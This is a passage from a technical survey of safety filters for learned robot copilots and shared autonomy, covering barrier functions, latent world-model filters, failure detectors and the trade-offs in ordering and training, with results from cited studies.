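Adaptation also takes time. *Robust Safety Filters for Lipschitz-Bounded Adaptive Closed-Loop Systems with Structured Uncertainties* (2026) applies the safety condition to a known reference model, while an adaptive controller makes the real machine follow that model. Until the controller has adapted, the machine's behaviour differs from the model's, so the filter has to add a margin for the difference.

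*Response-Aware Risk-Constrained Control Barrier Function With Application to Vehicles* (2026) uses the vehicle's measured response to judge how far the model is off and adjusts the safety margin during driving, so it doesn't need an accurate estimate of the road's grip. Its safety condition limits the average of the worst outcomes, so it is probabilistic and doesn't rule out every violation.

A change in grip can make even the usual safe response dangerous. *Braking within Barriers* (2025) considers a car whose left and right wheels are on surfaces with different friction. Braking as hard as each wheel allows gives the shortest stopping distance but creates the strongest turning force on the car. A filter that treated full braking as the safest command, as the cart's filter does, could make the car spin.

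#### Small violations on real robots

On real robots, model error often pushes the barrier value slightly below zero. In *VertexCBF* (2026), a wheeled robot drove among pedestrians using a barrier trained on an idealised model. The real robot's tyres slipped, its motors didn't respond as modelled, and its perception was noisy and delayed. The barrier value became slightly negative as people passed, but the robot didn't hit anyone.

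Derajić observed the same on a delivery robot that completed all ten of its obstacle courses. While the value is negative, the proof of forward invariance no longer applies. Derajić attributes the absence of collisions partly to extra space that the designer had added around the obstacles. This buffer works only for errors smaller than the added space.

### An unfamiliar but legitimate intention

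In the last case, the floor is dry and there is no box, but the pilot wants to do something new. The cart is half a metre from the wall, where the demonstrators always parked and stayed. The pilot wants to dock gently against the wall, perhaps to reach a charger.

Suppose their accelerations while parked averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 0.1 m/s², and the pilot commands +0.2 m/s². Even if the denoiser keeps 90% of the signal variance, the pilot's command has a weight of 0.08, and the average output is about +0.02 m/s². The random variation between outputs is five times as large as this average, so the pilot would hardly notice the joystick's effect.

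Yoneda and colleagues' block-pushing task shows how strongly a prior can pull toward old goals. Without the copilot, a surrogate pilot that gave no input never moved the block to a target. With the copilot at γ = 0.2, the block ended in one of the two target zones in 93% of episodes, more often the wrong one than the right one. A real pilot who wanted to leave the block alone would have had to work against the copilot.

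The filter also prevents docking, but for a different reason. The designer listed contact with the wall as an accident, so the filter never allows it. The pilot can move toward the wall, but the filter lowers the cart's maximum speed as it gets closer. With κ = 1, the cart can travel at about 10 centimetres a second when it is 10 centimetres from the limit, and at about one centimetre a second when it is one centimetre away.

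The designer can fix the filter by changing its rule, for example to forbid only contact above 0.1 m/s. A moving cart would then be safe whenever *d* is at least (*v*² − 0.01)/4, and the pilot could dock without any new data. To fix the prior, someone has to record demonstrations of docking and retrain the network. The copilot might then sometimes pull pilots into the wall when they only want to park, because the demonstrations would include both parking and docking.

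### Which failures give a warning

A designer can add a detector that watches a learned policy and raises an alarm when it is likely to fail. Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025), in *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, built one, called FIPER, that needs no recordings of failures. It combines two signals:

- **Unfamiliar observations.** One network has fixed random weights, and a second learns to copy its outputs using only observations from successful runs. The two agree on familiar observations and tend to disagree on unfamiliar ones.
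- **Uncertain actions.** The policy generates many possible plans for the same observation, and the detector measures their *entropy*, or how widely they are scattered. At a fork, half the plans may go left and half right. Their variance is high, but their entropy is low because they form two tight groups.

FIPER raises an alarm only if both signals stay high over a short window. In five tasks, two of them on real robots, it caught 91% of failures, on average after 30% of the allowed time. It also raised a false alarm in 35% of successful runs. When either signal alone could trigger an alarm, it caught nearly every failure but flagged 95% of successful runs.

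Conformal prediction can guarantee a limit on the detector's false alarms, but only for successful runs in familiar conditions. The guarantee doesn't cover missed failures, because that would require recordings of failures. The thresholds behind the figures above don't have this guarantee. With a stricter kind of threshold that does, FIPER caught 72% of failures and raised false alarms in 16% of successful runs.

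A policy can sometimes cope with unfamiliar conditions, so a detector has to recognise when it can. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Flow-Based Generalist Robot Policies*, Römer, Seeliger and colleagues (2026) fine-tune two copies of a pretrained policy on the same data in different orders. If the copies differ in how they turn noise into an action, the policy probably lacks relevant training data.

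This method did not flag 81% of successful runs, compared with 58% and 54% for two detectors that look for unfamiliar observations. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of that share and the share of failures caught, was 72%, eight points above the best alternative. Guessing would score 50%. These figures imply that it caught about 63% of failures.

In the real-robot tests, the second copy added 89 milliseconds to each decision, during which a cart at 4 m/s travels 36 centimetres. Four copies raised accuracy from 73% to 78% but added 251 milliseconds. A fast vehicle might not have time to respond to the alarm.

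Some failures don't produce unusual observations or uncertain actions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a monitor called Sentinel, which divides failure detection into two parts. According to Römer, Kobras and colleagues, one part checks whether successive plans agree, and the other uses a vision-language model to check whether the task is progressing. The second check could catch a robot that confidently repeats the wrong movement, but it is slow and reacts only after the error is visible.

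The table applies these ideas to the cart.

| Change | Warning from the learned prior | Warning from the filter |
|---|---|---|
| State no demonstrator visited | a detector can flag the unfamiliar speed | none needed, because the formula still holds |
| Box that the sensors report | none if the network doesn't receive the box as an input | the margin shrinks and the filter intervenes |
| Box that the sensors miss | none | none |
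| Slippery floor | none until the cart is unusually fast for its position | the cart brakes less than the model predicts, and the margin eventually becomes negative |
| Docking | the command is unusual, but so is an ordinary mistake | the filter can record every command it changes |

Neither method gives a warning when the sensor misses the box, so only another sensor or the pilot could detect it. The slippery floor also triggers no warning at first, and a filter can detect the problem early only if someone has programmed it to compare its predictions with what the cart does.

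Docking is especially hard for a detector that monitors a learned prior. The policies in these tests acted alone, but a copilot is meant to correct a pilot's unusual commands, so an alarm for every unusual command would be useless. A detector could instead look for persistence, because a pilot who repeats the same command for several seconds probably intends it.

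## When the safety filter is itself learned

Distance is enough to define a collision with a wall, but many accidents have no such formula. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025), in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, give the example of a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. A spill is easy to see in a camera image, but it is much harder to list the states that count as a spill or to write equations for how the sweets will slide. A spill can also become inevitable before it is visible. If the arm yanks the bottom of the bag up too quickly, slowing down afterwards won't prevent the spill.

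Engineers can train a safety filter on recordings. The filter still checks each command against a safety condition, but the condition and the filter's predictions both come from data. Like a learned prior, it can therefore fail in situations unlike those in the recordings.

### How a latent safety filter works

A *latent safety filter* replaces the hand-written state with a list of numbers that a neural network computes from camera images and other sensor readings. Researchers call this list the *latent state*, z. In one of Nakamura and colleagues' tests it had 544 numbers, far too many for a reachability grid. The designer builds and runs the filter as follows:

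1. Record images and actions from many kinds of run, including successes, random movements and accidents.
2. Train a *world model* on the recordings. Its *encoder* turns each observation into a latent state, and a second network predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action.
3. Label images as safe or failed, and train a classifier g(z) that is positive for safe images and negative for failures.
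4. Train a safety value function V(z) on futures that the world model predicts, which researchers call *imagined* futures. The training uses the safety Bellman equation, with g(z) as the margin. It also produces a fallback policy that picks the safest action.
5. At each moment of operation, encode the current observation and predict the latent state that the pilot's command would lead to. If V is above a small threshold there, pass the command. Otherwise, send the fallback action.

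The robot doesn't have to spill anything during step 4, and nobody has to demonstrate a recovery. But prediction errors build up over an imagined run, so in a simulated driving test, Nakamura and colleagues started each run from a recorded observation and stopped it after 25 steps.

The filter cut safety violations by 63.6% when it supervised a policy trained by imitation. People remotely controlling a real arm could grasp and pull the bag freely, and the filter corrected movements that would have spilled the sweets. *AnySafe* (2025) extends the method so that a user can change the failure set during operation by supplying an image of what the robot must avoid.

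Nakamura and colleagues state that even a perfectly computed V would assure safety only relative to the data used to train the world model and the classifier. The robot avoids failure as well as it can within its representation of the world, which may be wrong.

### Escapes that exist only in the model

V(z) is positive if the world model predicts that at least one action leads to safety. Because the calculation uses the best predicted outcome, one overly optimistic prediction can make a state with no escape look safe. Suppose the robot has ten possible actions in such a state, and the world model has an independent 5% chance of wrongly predicting an escape for each. The chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

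Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025), in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, give an example of a false escape. They trained a world model on images of a simulated car, but no recording showed the car entering a certain rectangular hazard. When they had the model predict a drive into the hazard, the predicted images showed the car jumping to a safe place elsewhere. With no training data from inside the hazard, the model produced an image similar to those it was trained on. A check of the predicted state alone could miss this error, because that state looks normal.

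Seo and colleagues instead check whether the *transition*, the combination of a state and an action, is familiar. They train several networks to predict the same next latent state. The networks tend to agree on familiar transitions and disagree on unfamiliar ones. The measure of disagreement, u, is the entropy of the pooled predictions minus the average entropy of the individual predictions. The subtraction removes randomness that all the networks expect, such as sensor noise. The filter's margin becomes

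the smaller of g(z) and c · (u_max − u)

where c is a positive constant. A transition whose disagreement exceeds u_max now counts as a failure. Because the Bellman equation looks ahead, the filter also avoids states from which the robot could no longer return to familiar ones.

Conformal prediction calibrates u_max on recordings held back from training. As with the failure detector FIPER, this can limit false alarms on familiar transitions but can't guarantee that the filter catches unfamiliar ones.

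In the first test, the car's filter was trained on 1,000 safe recordings and no failures. It correctly classified 93% of the safe states and 95% of the unsafe ones. Calibration matters a great deal, since raising u_max by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states classified correctly to 43%.

In the second, a simulated arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The training data were 3,000 runs, both safe and unsafe, except where the table notes otherwise. A learned policy chose the actions, and each filter was tested from 1,000 starting positions.

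| Filter | Success | Failure | Timeout | Actions filtered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Recorded failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| Unfamiliar transitions only, trained on successful runs | 71% | 28% | 1% | 14% |
| Recorded failures and unfamiliar transitions | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| The same, without removing expected randomness from u | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

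The full method halved the failure rate, but one run in five still failed and the filter intervened on more than a third of actions. Leaving the expected randomness in u prevented slightly more failures but made many more runs time out.

Seo and colleagues also had a person steer a real robot arm in the block-stacking game Jenga. The world model had learned from 720 runs, 90 of which ended in failure. The person could tilt and pull blocks freely, but the filter intervened when a movement risked toppling the tower. A filter without the uncertainty measure let the tower fall.

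### When the networks agree on a wrong prediction

Networks that learn from the same recordings can all make the same mistake. Cao and Bansal (2026) tested this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in the training data. Seo and colleagues' measure of disagreement between networks hardly changed, and the car collided with an obstacle.

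Cao and Bansal instead compare each predicted latent state with the one the robot observes a step later, and take the distance between them as the prediction error. The program uses recent errors to compute a radius around the next prediction, finds the lowest V within that radius and uses it in the usual check. Larger errors widen the radius, which makes the filter intervene earlier.

Only 20% of predictions are meant to fall outside the radius. After each miss, the program lowers the permitted miss rate by four percentage points, which widens the radius. After each prediction that falls inside, it raises the rate by one point. These changes balance when one prediction in five misses. A cap on the radius limits how far the search can stray into latent states that could never occur.

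This filter can react only to errors that have already appeared. On a slippery floor, the earlier cart can brake at only 1.5 m/s² instead of 2. While the pilot coasts, the cart moves exactly as predicted, so the radius stays small. Once it brakes hard, it ends each tenth of a second only 0.05 m/s faster than predicted. If the latent state were distance and speed, a radius of 0.05 would lower the margin at 4 m/s by about 0.11 metres, but the true margin is 1.33 metres lower than the model assumes.

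In the car simulation, the error was visible early enough for the filter to steer away. Cao and Bansal then simulated an arm carrying a globe past a vase and changed the timing of the predictions or delayed the images. Their filter had the highest success rate under these changes. Seo and colleagues' filter had the fewest failures, but it often classified the situation as unfamiliar and stalled the arm.

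In the hardware test, a robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. Over 480 runs, the arm replayed recorded successes and failures under four filters. In familiar conditions, all four prevented many of the recorded failures. When the images arrived ten steps (two-thirds of a second) late, the best competing filter prevented half as many failures as Cao and Bansal's. Since the arm replayed fixed actions, the test doesn't show how a pilot would respond to the interventions.

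Cao and Bansal prove a limit on how often the prediction error exceeds the radius. The limit is weak with their hardware settings, guaranteeing only that, with at least 75% probability, the error stays within the radius for at least about 44% of the steps in a ten-second run. The theorem assumes that the run resembles the calibration runs, which may not hold once the filter starts making recovery movements. It also doesn't limit how often accidents happen.

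### How many safe actions a learned filter blocks

A filter could prevent every accident by blocking every command, so evaluating it also requires counting the safe actions it blocks. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, November 2026) measures how many safe actions a filter has to block because its encoder has discarded information. If a safe situation and a dangerous one produce the same latent state, the filter has to treat them alike.

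Two recordings almost never have the same latent state, so Mootz and colleagues group similar states and actions into *cells*. The *overlap* is the share of safe transitions whose cell also contains a dangerous one. Suppose 40 out of 100 safe transitions share a cell with a dangerous one. To block every dangerous transition, a filter that makes one decision per cell must also block those 40, so the overlap, 40%, is the smallest share of safe transitions it can block. Their proof is essentially this argument. The overlap also depends on the size of the cells, so it's more useful for comparing encoders than as a measure on its own.

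One experiment compared three encoders in a simulated maze, where a ball had to reach a goal without touching the walls or an obstacle that moved between episodes. The obstacle was visible only in the images, while separate sensors gave the ball's position and speed. Each filter was set to let through about 2% of dangerous actions, using a classifier that could make finer distinctions than the cells.

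| Encoder | Overlap | Safe actions blocked | Dangers from the obstacle let through | Goals reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The world model's own | 96–97% | 30% | 15% | 39% |
| The world model's own, trained with safety labels as well | 94–96% | 32% | 12% | 32% |
| Separate encoder trained only on safety labels | 44–46% | 16% | 3% | 72% |

Without a filter, the ball also reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 37% of all episodes ended at a wall and 11% at the obstacle. The filter with the separate encoder reduced the wall and obstacle figures to 6% and 1%.

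To find out why the encoders differed, Mootz and colleagues made 600 pairs of scenes that differed only in the obstacle's position, so that the same action was safe in one scene and dangerous in the other. With the world model's own encoder, the filter made the same decision for both scenes in every pair. That encoder had learned to predict the ball's motion but left the obstacle out of its representation, although the obstacle was plainly visible in the images. With the separate encoder, the filter judged both scenes correctly in 86% of the pairs.

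The filter could meet the overall 2% limit while missing 15% of the dangers from the obstacle, because most dangers in the data came from the walls, and it could infer those from the ball's position. The limit also applies only to actions like the random ones used for calibration, and a pilot might steer toward the obstacle much more often.

All these results come from one maze and one world model. The classifiers also weren't the best possible, since one given the obstacle's exact position blocked 26% of safe actions, more than the one using the separate encoder.

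### Barrier functions learned from demonstrations

When engineers know the dynamics, they can learn a filter from demonstrations and still prove that it works. Robey, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations*, look for a function h that meets three conditions, each with a margin to spare:

- h is positive at the demonstrated states, apart from those near the edge of the data.
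- h is negative at sample points in a thin layer around the data.
- At every demonstrated state, the expert's action satisfies the barrier condition.

The expert's action is evidence that a safe command exists. When the cart is 5 metres from the wall at 4 m/s, a demonstrator who brakes at 1.8 m/s² makes h = *d* − *v*²/4 fall at a rate of 0.4. With κ = 1, the condition allows h to fall at a rate of up to 1, so the filter can pass any command that stays within that limit, such as braking at 1.5 m/s². The filter uses the demonstrations to find a safe set but doesn't shift the pilot's commands toward what the demonstrators usually did.

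A network could satisfy all three conditions at the sample points and violate them in between. Robey and colleagues rule this out by limiting how steep the function is. In their two-dimensional example, h is at most −0.3 at the samples in the outer layer, and every point in that layer lies within 0.033 of a sample. If h changes by less than 9 per unit of distance, it rises by less than 0.3 over that gap and stays below zero between samples. Similar calculations cover the other two conditions.

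This check needs densely packed samples. At 60 points per dimension, two dimensions need 3,600 samples and six need about 47 billion, so the number of samples grows exponentially with dimension, as it does for a reachability grid. Demonstrations help by narrowing the region engineers need to cover. Robey and colleagues verified every condition for the two-dimensional example. They also learned barriers for two simulated aircraft with six state variables in total, one from an automatic controller's flights and one from people playing a browser game. In trials from every starting position tested, both barriers kept the aircraft apart, but these trials don't prove that the barriers always will.

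The method also assumes exact knowledge of the dynamics and the state. Lindemann, Robey and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Robust Output Control Barrier Functions from Safe Expert Demonstrations*, allow errors in the dynamics model and in a state estimated from camera images, if limits on those errors are known. They tested this version in a driving simulator.

For larger systems, engineers can settle for a statistical check. Kim, Sharpless and colleagues (2025), in *Reachability Barrier Networks*, use known dynamics but no demonstrations, and train a network to satisfy the reachability equation directly. They tested it on three simulated cars avoiding each other, with nine state variables in total. At κ = 0.5, a standard learned barrier wrongly rated 28.2% of test runs as safe, compared with 1.4% for their network. A conformal correction reduced their network's rate to zero, but the corrected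 filter wrongly rated 12% of runs as unsafe.

### Making the data itself the safe set

A designer may have safe demonstrations but no list of accidents and no equations of motion. The designer can then treat states unlike those in the demonstrations as the failure set. The resulting filter keeps the machine near the demonstration data, as a learned prior does, but changes only commands that would take the machine away from that data.

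Castañeda, Nishimura and colleagues (2023), in *In-Distribution Barrier Functions*, train a network B to be positive at states like those in the demonstrations and negative elsewhere. The demonstrated actions must also satisfy the barrier condition, which here limits how fast B may fall. A function with these properties is an *in-distribution barrier function*. The recordings contain no unsafe states, so the program has to create its own examples:

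1. Train an imitation model that estimates how likely a demonstrator was to take each action.
2. At a recorded state, pick random actions and keep those that the model rates as unlikely.
3. Predict where each of these actions would lead one step later, and train B to be negative there.

Castañeda and colleagues tested the filter, which received only images, on simple controllers that ignored obstacles. It reduced the share of time in collision or out of bounds from 47% to 0.3% in a simulated room, and the share of time in collision from 81% to 1.6% in a driving simulation. At its strictest setting, a filter that only blocked unlikely actions reduced these shares to 2.5% and 8.8%, and it changed the commands more. Each figure comes from only 20 simulations. Castañeda and colleagues also note that their training enforces the conditions only at individual points, so nothing guarantees that the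 machine stays near the data.

Kang, Gradu and colleagues (2022), in *Lyapunov Density Models*, explain why blocking unlikely actions isn't enough. A familiar action can lead to a state where every further action is unfamiliar. Let P(x, u) be the density of a state and action in the recordings, which is high where there are many similar examples. For a state x and an action u, the largest Lyapunov density model is

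G(x, u) = the smallest achievable value of the highest −log P from now on

The program computes G by finding the least familiar moment in every possible continuation and keeping the continuation where that moment is most familiar. The safety value function has the same structure, but uses distance instead of familiarity.

Suppose the density must stay at 0.1 or above. Action A has a density of 0.5 but leads to a state where the best available action has a density of 0.01. Action B has a density of 0.2, and so does every action after it. A simple threshold on each action's own density allows both. But G is 4.6 for A and 1.6 for B, and the limit is −log 0.1 = 2.3, so the density model allows only B. Planning a fixed number of steps ahead doesn't always solve the problem, because an unfamiliar state may lie beyond the last step.

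With an exact G, a machine that starts within the limit can stay above the chosen density forever. A learned G has errors, and Kang and colleagues prove a weaker bound that depends on those errors. The limit also needs tuning. In a simulation, a one-legged hopping robot fell over with a loose limit and hopped to its goal with a moderate one. With a strict limit, it stayed near the data by standing still and didn't reach its goal.

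Staying near the data prevents accidents only if the data contain no accidents and no states from which an accident is inevitable. A density model trained on many crashes would assign crashes a high density. Kang and colleagues also point out that a learned model can be wrong about states that are common in the data. The filter may also block harmless commands because they are new. If the cart's demonstrators always held a steady speed 20 metres from the wall, Castañeda and colleagues' training could label the state reached by accelerating there as unsafe, even though the cart would have plenty of room to stop.

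Recordings of accidents can make a filter safer if someone labels them as failures. In Seo and colleagues' block test, the filter trained on both successful and failed runs failed less often than the one trained only on successful runs.

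## Placing a filter after a learned copilot

The simplest way to combine a learned copilot with a safety filter is to run them in sequence. The copilot corrects the pilot's command, then the filter checks the result and determines what reaches the motors. The proof of forward invariance does not depend on where a command comes from, so the filter's guarantee covers a copilot's output under the same conditions as a pilot's.

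A good copilot also reduces how often the filter changes a command. When the pilot commands +1 at 5 metres and 4 m/s, the barrier filter with κ = 1 leaves unchanged roughly five in six outputs of a denoiser that keeps half the signal variance. If the denoiser keeps 90%, the filter changes nearly every output.

### Why the filter comes last

If the denoiser ran after the filter, it could make a safe command unsafe again. Suppose the cart is 4 metres from the wall at 4 m/s, where only full braking avoids a collision. The filter changes the pilot's +1 to −2. If the demonstrators' accelerations in this state average −1.8 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a denoiser that keeps 90% of the signal variance turns −2 into about −1.85. If the cart holds this command, it hits the wall at 1.1 m/s.

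Blending after the filter can do more damage. If the filter outputs −2 and the pilot commands +1, an equal blend gives −0.5. Sambhus and colleagues' legged robot used this order, which may partly explain why it came closer to the cylinders than planned.

A blend of two safe choices can be unsafe. Suppose a small robot approaches a post with a radius of 0.3 metres. The pilot's path passes half a metre to the left of the post's centre, and the copilot's passes half a metre to the right. Both paths are clear, but their average goes through the centre of the post. Any blend that gives the pilot between 20% and 80% of the weight causes a collision.

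Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, made this point about linear blending, then common in assistive wheelchairs. Trautman shows that blending is the right calculation if the robot's preferences form a single bell curve around one best path. Near a post there is a good path on each side, and the average of the two may be the worst option. Trautman's alternative keeps several candidate paths and uses the pilot's input to help choose among them.

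Averaging commands doesn't cause this problem under a barrier condition. At any given moment, the condition has the form p · u ≥ q, so if two commands satisfy it, every weighted average of them does too. Averaging whole paths or target positions can cause the problem. So can averaging commands under a last-resort filter, because a car close to a post may be able to avoid it by steering hard left or hard right but not by going straight.

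A filter that runs after the blend prevents the collision, but it doesn't restore either of the good paths. If the blended command points straight at the post, the robot stops in front of it, and the pilot has to steer around it.

### BarrierIK

The pilot of a robot arm usually steers the gripper, and a program calculates joint angles that put it in the right place. This calculation, called *inverse kinematics*, is a natural place for a collision check because it determines where the elbow and forearm will go, and these can hit something even when the gripper is clear.

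BarrierIK, the method in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*, puts the barrier condition inside this calculation:

1. The pilot sets a target position and orientation for the gripper.
2. A guidance program proposes another target, suited to grasping an object.
3. The system blends the two targets. The guidance has less weight when the two positions are far apart.
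4. A solver looks for joint angles that follow the blended target smoothly and satisfy the barrier condition.

The barrier h is the distance between the arm and an obstacle, minus a margin. In each step, h may fall by at most c₁h + c₂h³, where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. The solver only approximates this condition and applies it at separate time steps, so the arm can still briefly enter an obstacle.

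In simulation, the arm followed fixed paths without a pilot. In one scene, the path led through the openings of a shelf and was designed to graze its frame. In the other, three cylinders moved slowly around the gripper. The table compares BarrierIK's results with those of two other solvers, averaged over 40 runs.

| Solver | Collisions, shelf | Collisions, moving cylinders | Joint jerk, shelf (rad/s³) | Joint jerk, moving cylinders (rad/s³) |
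|---|---|---|---|---|
| No obstacle avoidance | 44.1 | 13.4 | 48 | 46 |
| Penalty for getting close | 19.3 | 1.6 | 57 | 34 |
| BarrierIK | 16.8 | 2.1 | 66 | 54 |

BarrierIK caused about as many collisions as the penalty did, but they were shorter and shallower. Its joints also moved less smoothly.

Ten people then used a virtual-reality headset and handheld controllers to steer a simulated arm. They had to put three cubes in a basket without hitting the surrounding clutter. Each person tried all three solvers with and without guidance, five times each. A trial failed if it took more than three minutes, involved more than five collisions or sent a cube out of the workspace.

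Success was around 80% in most conditions, with no significant differences between any two conditions. Guidance tended to increase collisions when the solver had no barrier. BarrierIK without guidance had the fewest collisions overall, and guidance with BarrierIK had the fewest of the three guided modes. Guidance with BarrierIK had the best average rating for workload, control, assistance and safety combined, though no differences in ratings were significant. The guidance followed hand-written rules, so the study tests the order of blending and filtering but not a learned copilot.

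Sun (2025), in *A Shared Autonomy Framework for Assisted Teleoperation Using Control Barrier Functions*, found more serious problems with BarrierIK. Sun, who also worked on BarrierIK, ran it without guidance and compared it with three guided controllers that apply barrier conditions to joint velocities. On fixed paths, BarrierIK collided about four to nine times per run, while the other three never did. The pattern was the same when four people steered the arm. A filter that runs last therefore protects the robot only if its calculation is sound.

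One of Sun's controllers blends the pilot's and the guidance's targets before filtering. Another gives the filter both velocities and minimises a weighted sum of the squared distances to them. These are nearly the same calculation, because

w‖u − a‖² + (1 − w)‖u − b‖² = ‖u − (wa + (1 − w)b)‖² + a constant

where a and b are the two velocities and w is the weight on the first. Minimising the left-hand side is the same as finding the allowed command closest to the blend. The first version, however, updated only about 20 times a second, compared with about 50 for the second, and people had to wait for the arm to catch up. It failed in almost 40% of shelf trials, the highest rate of the four controllers. The delay probably explains this better than where the blending took place.

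### Corrections that lead out of the recordings

A filter can keep a robot safe but make its copilot unreliable. Suppose the copilot was trained only on recordings of an arm moving straight from a table to a box. If a person reaches across the table, a barrier filter may push the arm 20 centimetres to one side. The new position is safe, but the copilot wasn't trained on what to do there, so its next action may be wrong and the error can compound.

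Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, designed a filter that avoids this by changing the arm's speed but not its path. It works as follows:

1. A diffusion policy outputs a sequence of movements.
2. The program computes the fastest smooth motion through all the resulting positions, within the robot's limits on speed, acceleration and jerk.
3. At each safety step, the filter takes the next short stretch of this motion and adds a stop along the same path.
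4. It computes all the space the arm could occupy during this motion, allowing for tracking errors. It also computes all the space a person or object could reach, given limits on their speed and acceleration, sensor delays and measurement errors.
5. If the two regions don't overlap, the arm carries out the next stretch. Otherwise, it carries out the last stop that passed the check.

The arm starts with a verified stop and moves on only when it has found another, so it always has one available. For tasks that involve touching people, the filter also allows contact if the arm's kinetic energy is below an injury limit.

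Slowing down could itself be unfamiliar to the policy, because demonstrators rarely stop halfway. Römer and colleagues therefore leave velocity out of the policy's input. On the real robot, it receives only camera images and joint angles, so a slow arm and a fast arm in the same posture produce the same joint readings.

The arm's policy can leave out speed because it outputs changes in joint angle, which depend mainly on the arm's position. The cart's copilot needs the speed, because at 3 metres from the wall the cart has to brake almost fully at 3.4 m/s and hardly at all at 0.5 m/s. The experiments also don't show how much leaving out speed helps the arm. In simulation, braking did little harm even though the policy received positions from the last two time steps, from which speed can be calculated.

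#### Simulated and real tasks

The simulated arm had to lift a block, move a can and fit a square nut onto a peg while a ball moved around the table. Each figure comes from 100 runs per task.

| Method | Lift | Can | Nut | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original controller, no protection | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.74 | 0.91 |
| Joint controller, filter off | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.34 | 0.70 |
| Barrier-function filter | 0.11 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
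| Braking along the path, no contact allowed | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.69 |
| Braking along the path, gentle contact allowed | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.72 |

The joint controller's success is about 0.7 with or without the braking filter, down from 0.91. Römer and colleagues attribute most of that drop to small errors in converting gripper movements into joint angles. Braking itself barely lowered success, while the barrier filter eliminated nearly all of it.

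On real robots, the tasks were sorting blocks beside a person, taking blocks from a person's hand and putting a fork into a printed face's mouth. The success rate averaged 0.79 without the filter and 0.80 with it. Every run without the filter broke a safety condition, for an average of 56% of the time, while no run with the filter broke one. An arm that moves too fast near a person breaks a condition even if it doesn't hit them.

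Römer and colleagues compared braking with a barrier filter only on the sorting task. Braking succeeded in 24 of 30 runs and the barrier filter in 13. Plots of the arm's movements show that the barrier filter often pushed the arm outside the region covered by the recordings, where the policy struggled to recover.

### Does every correction hurt?

Römer and colleagues tested only one barrier-filter design, and its success ranged from 0.04 in simulation to 0.43 on the real robot. The result is therefore weak evidence about barrier filters in general. A different barrier rate, or a policy trained on more varied recordings, might have done better.

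*RAIL* (Jung, Anthony and colleagues, 2024) found that a filter can also help. Its filter checks each plan and keeps a stopping manoeuvre in reserve. In a simulated task, a robot arm had to pick up a can from among other objects and put it in a bin. The filter reduced a diffusion policy's overall success from 78% to 68%, but raised the share of runs that succeeded without breaking a safety condition from 58% to 68%. With another imitation method, that share fell from 62% to 58%. The unfiltered policies often succeeded by pushing clutter aside, so comparing overall success rates overstates how much the filter hurt performance.

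The diffusion policy took nearly twice as long with the filter because the two often conflicted. In one run, the policy repeatedly generated unsafe plans until the filter could accept one.

In *Dexterous In-Hand Object Pose Reaching with Learned Safety Filters* (2026), a filter also reduced success only moderately. A robot hand had to turn objects to target positions. With the filter, its success rate fell from 95.2% to 91.5% at a coarse tolerance and from 75.6% to 67.2% at a precise one. The filter reduced the number of drops from 16 to 4 in 1,200 attempts.

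Braking along the path also has limits. If a box permanently blocks the way, the arm stops and never finishes. Römer and colleagues leave such obstacles to future work. Stopping isn't safe for every machine, either. An aeroplane can't stop in the air, and a car that stops on a motorway may be hit from behind. The F-16 over Arizona survived because its automatic system steered it off its path.

#### Training for interventions

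A designer can instead train the policy on recordings of the places a filter might push it to. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a real robot arm with two pretrained models, π0.5 and GR00T N1.5. An obstacle always blocked the direct route. Each model was trained on 50 ordinary demonstrations and 150 more of the kind listed in the table, which shows success over 20 runs.

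| Extra demonstrations | Filter | π0.5, sponge | π0.5, drawer | GR00T, sponge | GR00T, drawer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | none | 30% | 45% | 35% | 70% |
| Ordinary | barrier | 5% | 5% | 40% | 40% |
| Curved and offset paths, no blocking obstacle | barrier | 65% | 75% | 75% | 70% |
| Detours over and around obstacles | barrier | 75% | 90% | 75% | 90% |

Every run in the first row included a collision, and none of the filtered runs did. With ordinary demonstrations, the barrier filter lowered success in three of the four columns. Varied demonstrations more than made up for this in most cases, with the same total number of recordings. The loss in success therefore depends on the recordings as well as on how the filter intervenes.

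The filter was still necessary after training on varied recordings. When Huang and colleagues switched it off for the sponge task, π0.5 avoided collisions in only 80% of runs after training on varied paths and 65% after training on detours. With unfamiliar obstacles, these figures fell to 50% and 35%.

Huang and colleagues also prove that adding recordings brings the training data closer to the states a filtered robot will visit, if the new recordings are closer to those states than the old ones. Designers can't check this condition in advance, because the states the robot will visit depend on the policy, the filter and the scene.

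A policy that learns by trial and error can practise with the filter running. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses the same filter during training and use, so the policy trains with the filter's corrections and learns to avoid triggering unnecessary ones. This would suit residual copilots, which already train in simulation. A diffusion copilot learns only from recordings, so it would need recordings made with the filter on. Researchers can also build the constraint into the denoising steps. *TAIL-Safe* (2026) instead uses a recovery filter that guides a policy back to states where the training data suggest it can succeed.

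### What changes with a human pilot

The policies tested by Römer, Jung and Huang and their colleagues all acted without a pilot. A pilot could correct some of the problems a filter causes. If the filter pushes the arm to one side, the pilot can see this and steer back, even if no recording shows how. But the copilot has to let those commands through. At a low γ, partial diffusion would preserve much of the pilot's steering, while at a high γ it might replace that steering with a movement that makes no sense in the new position.

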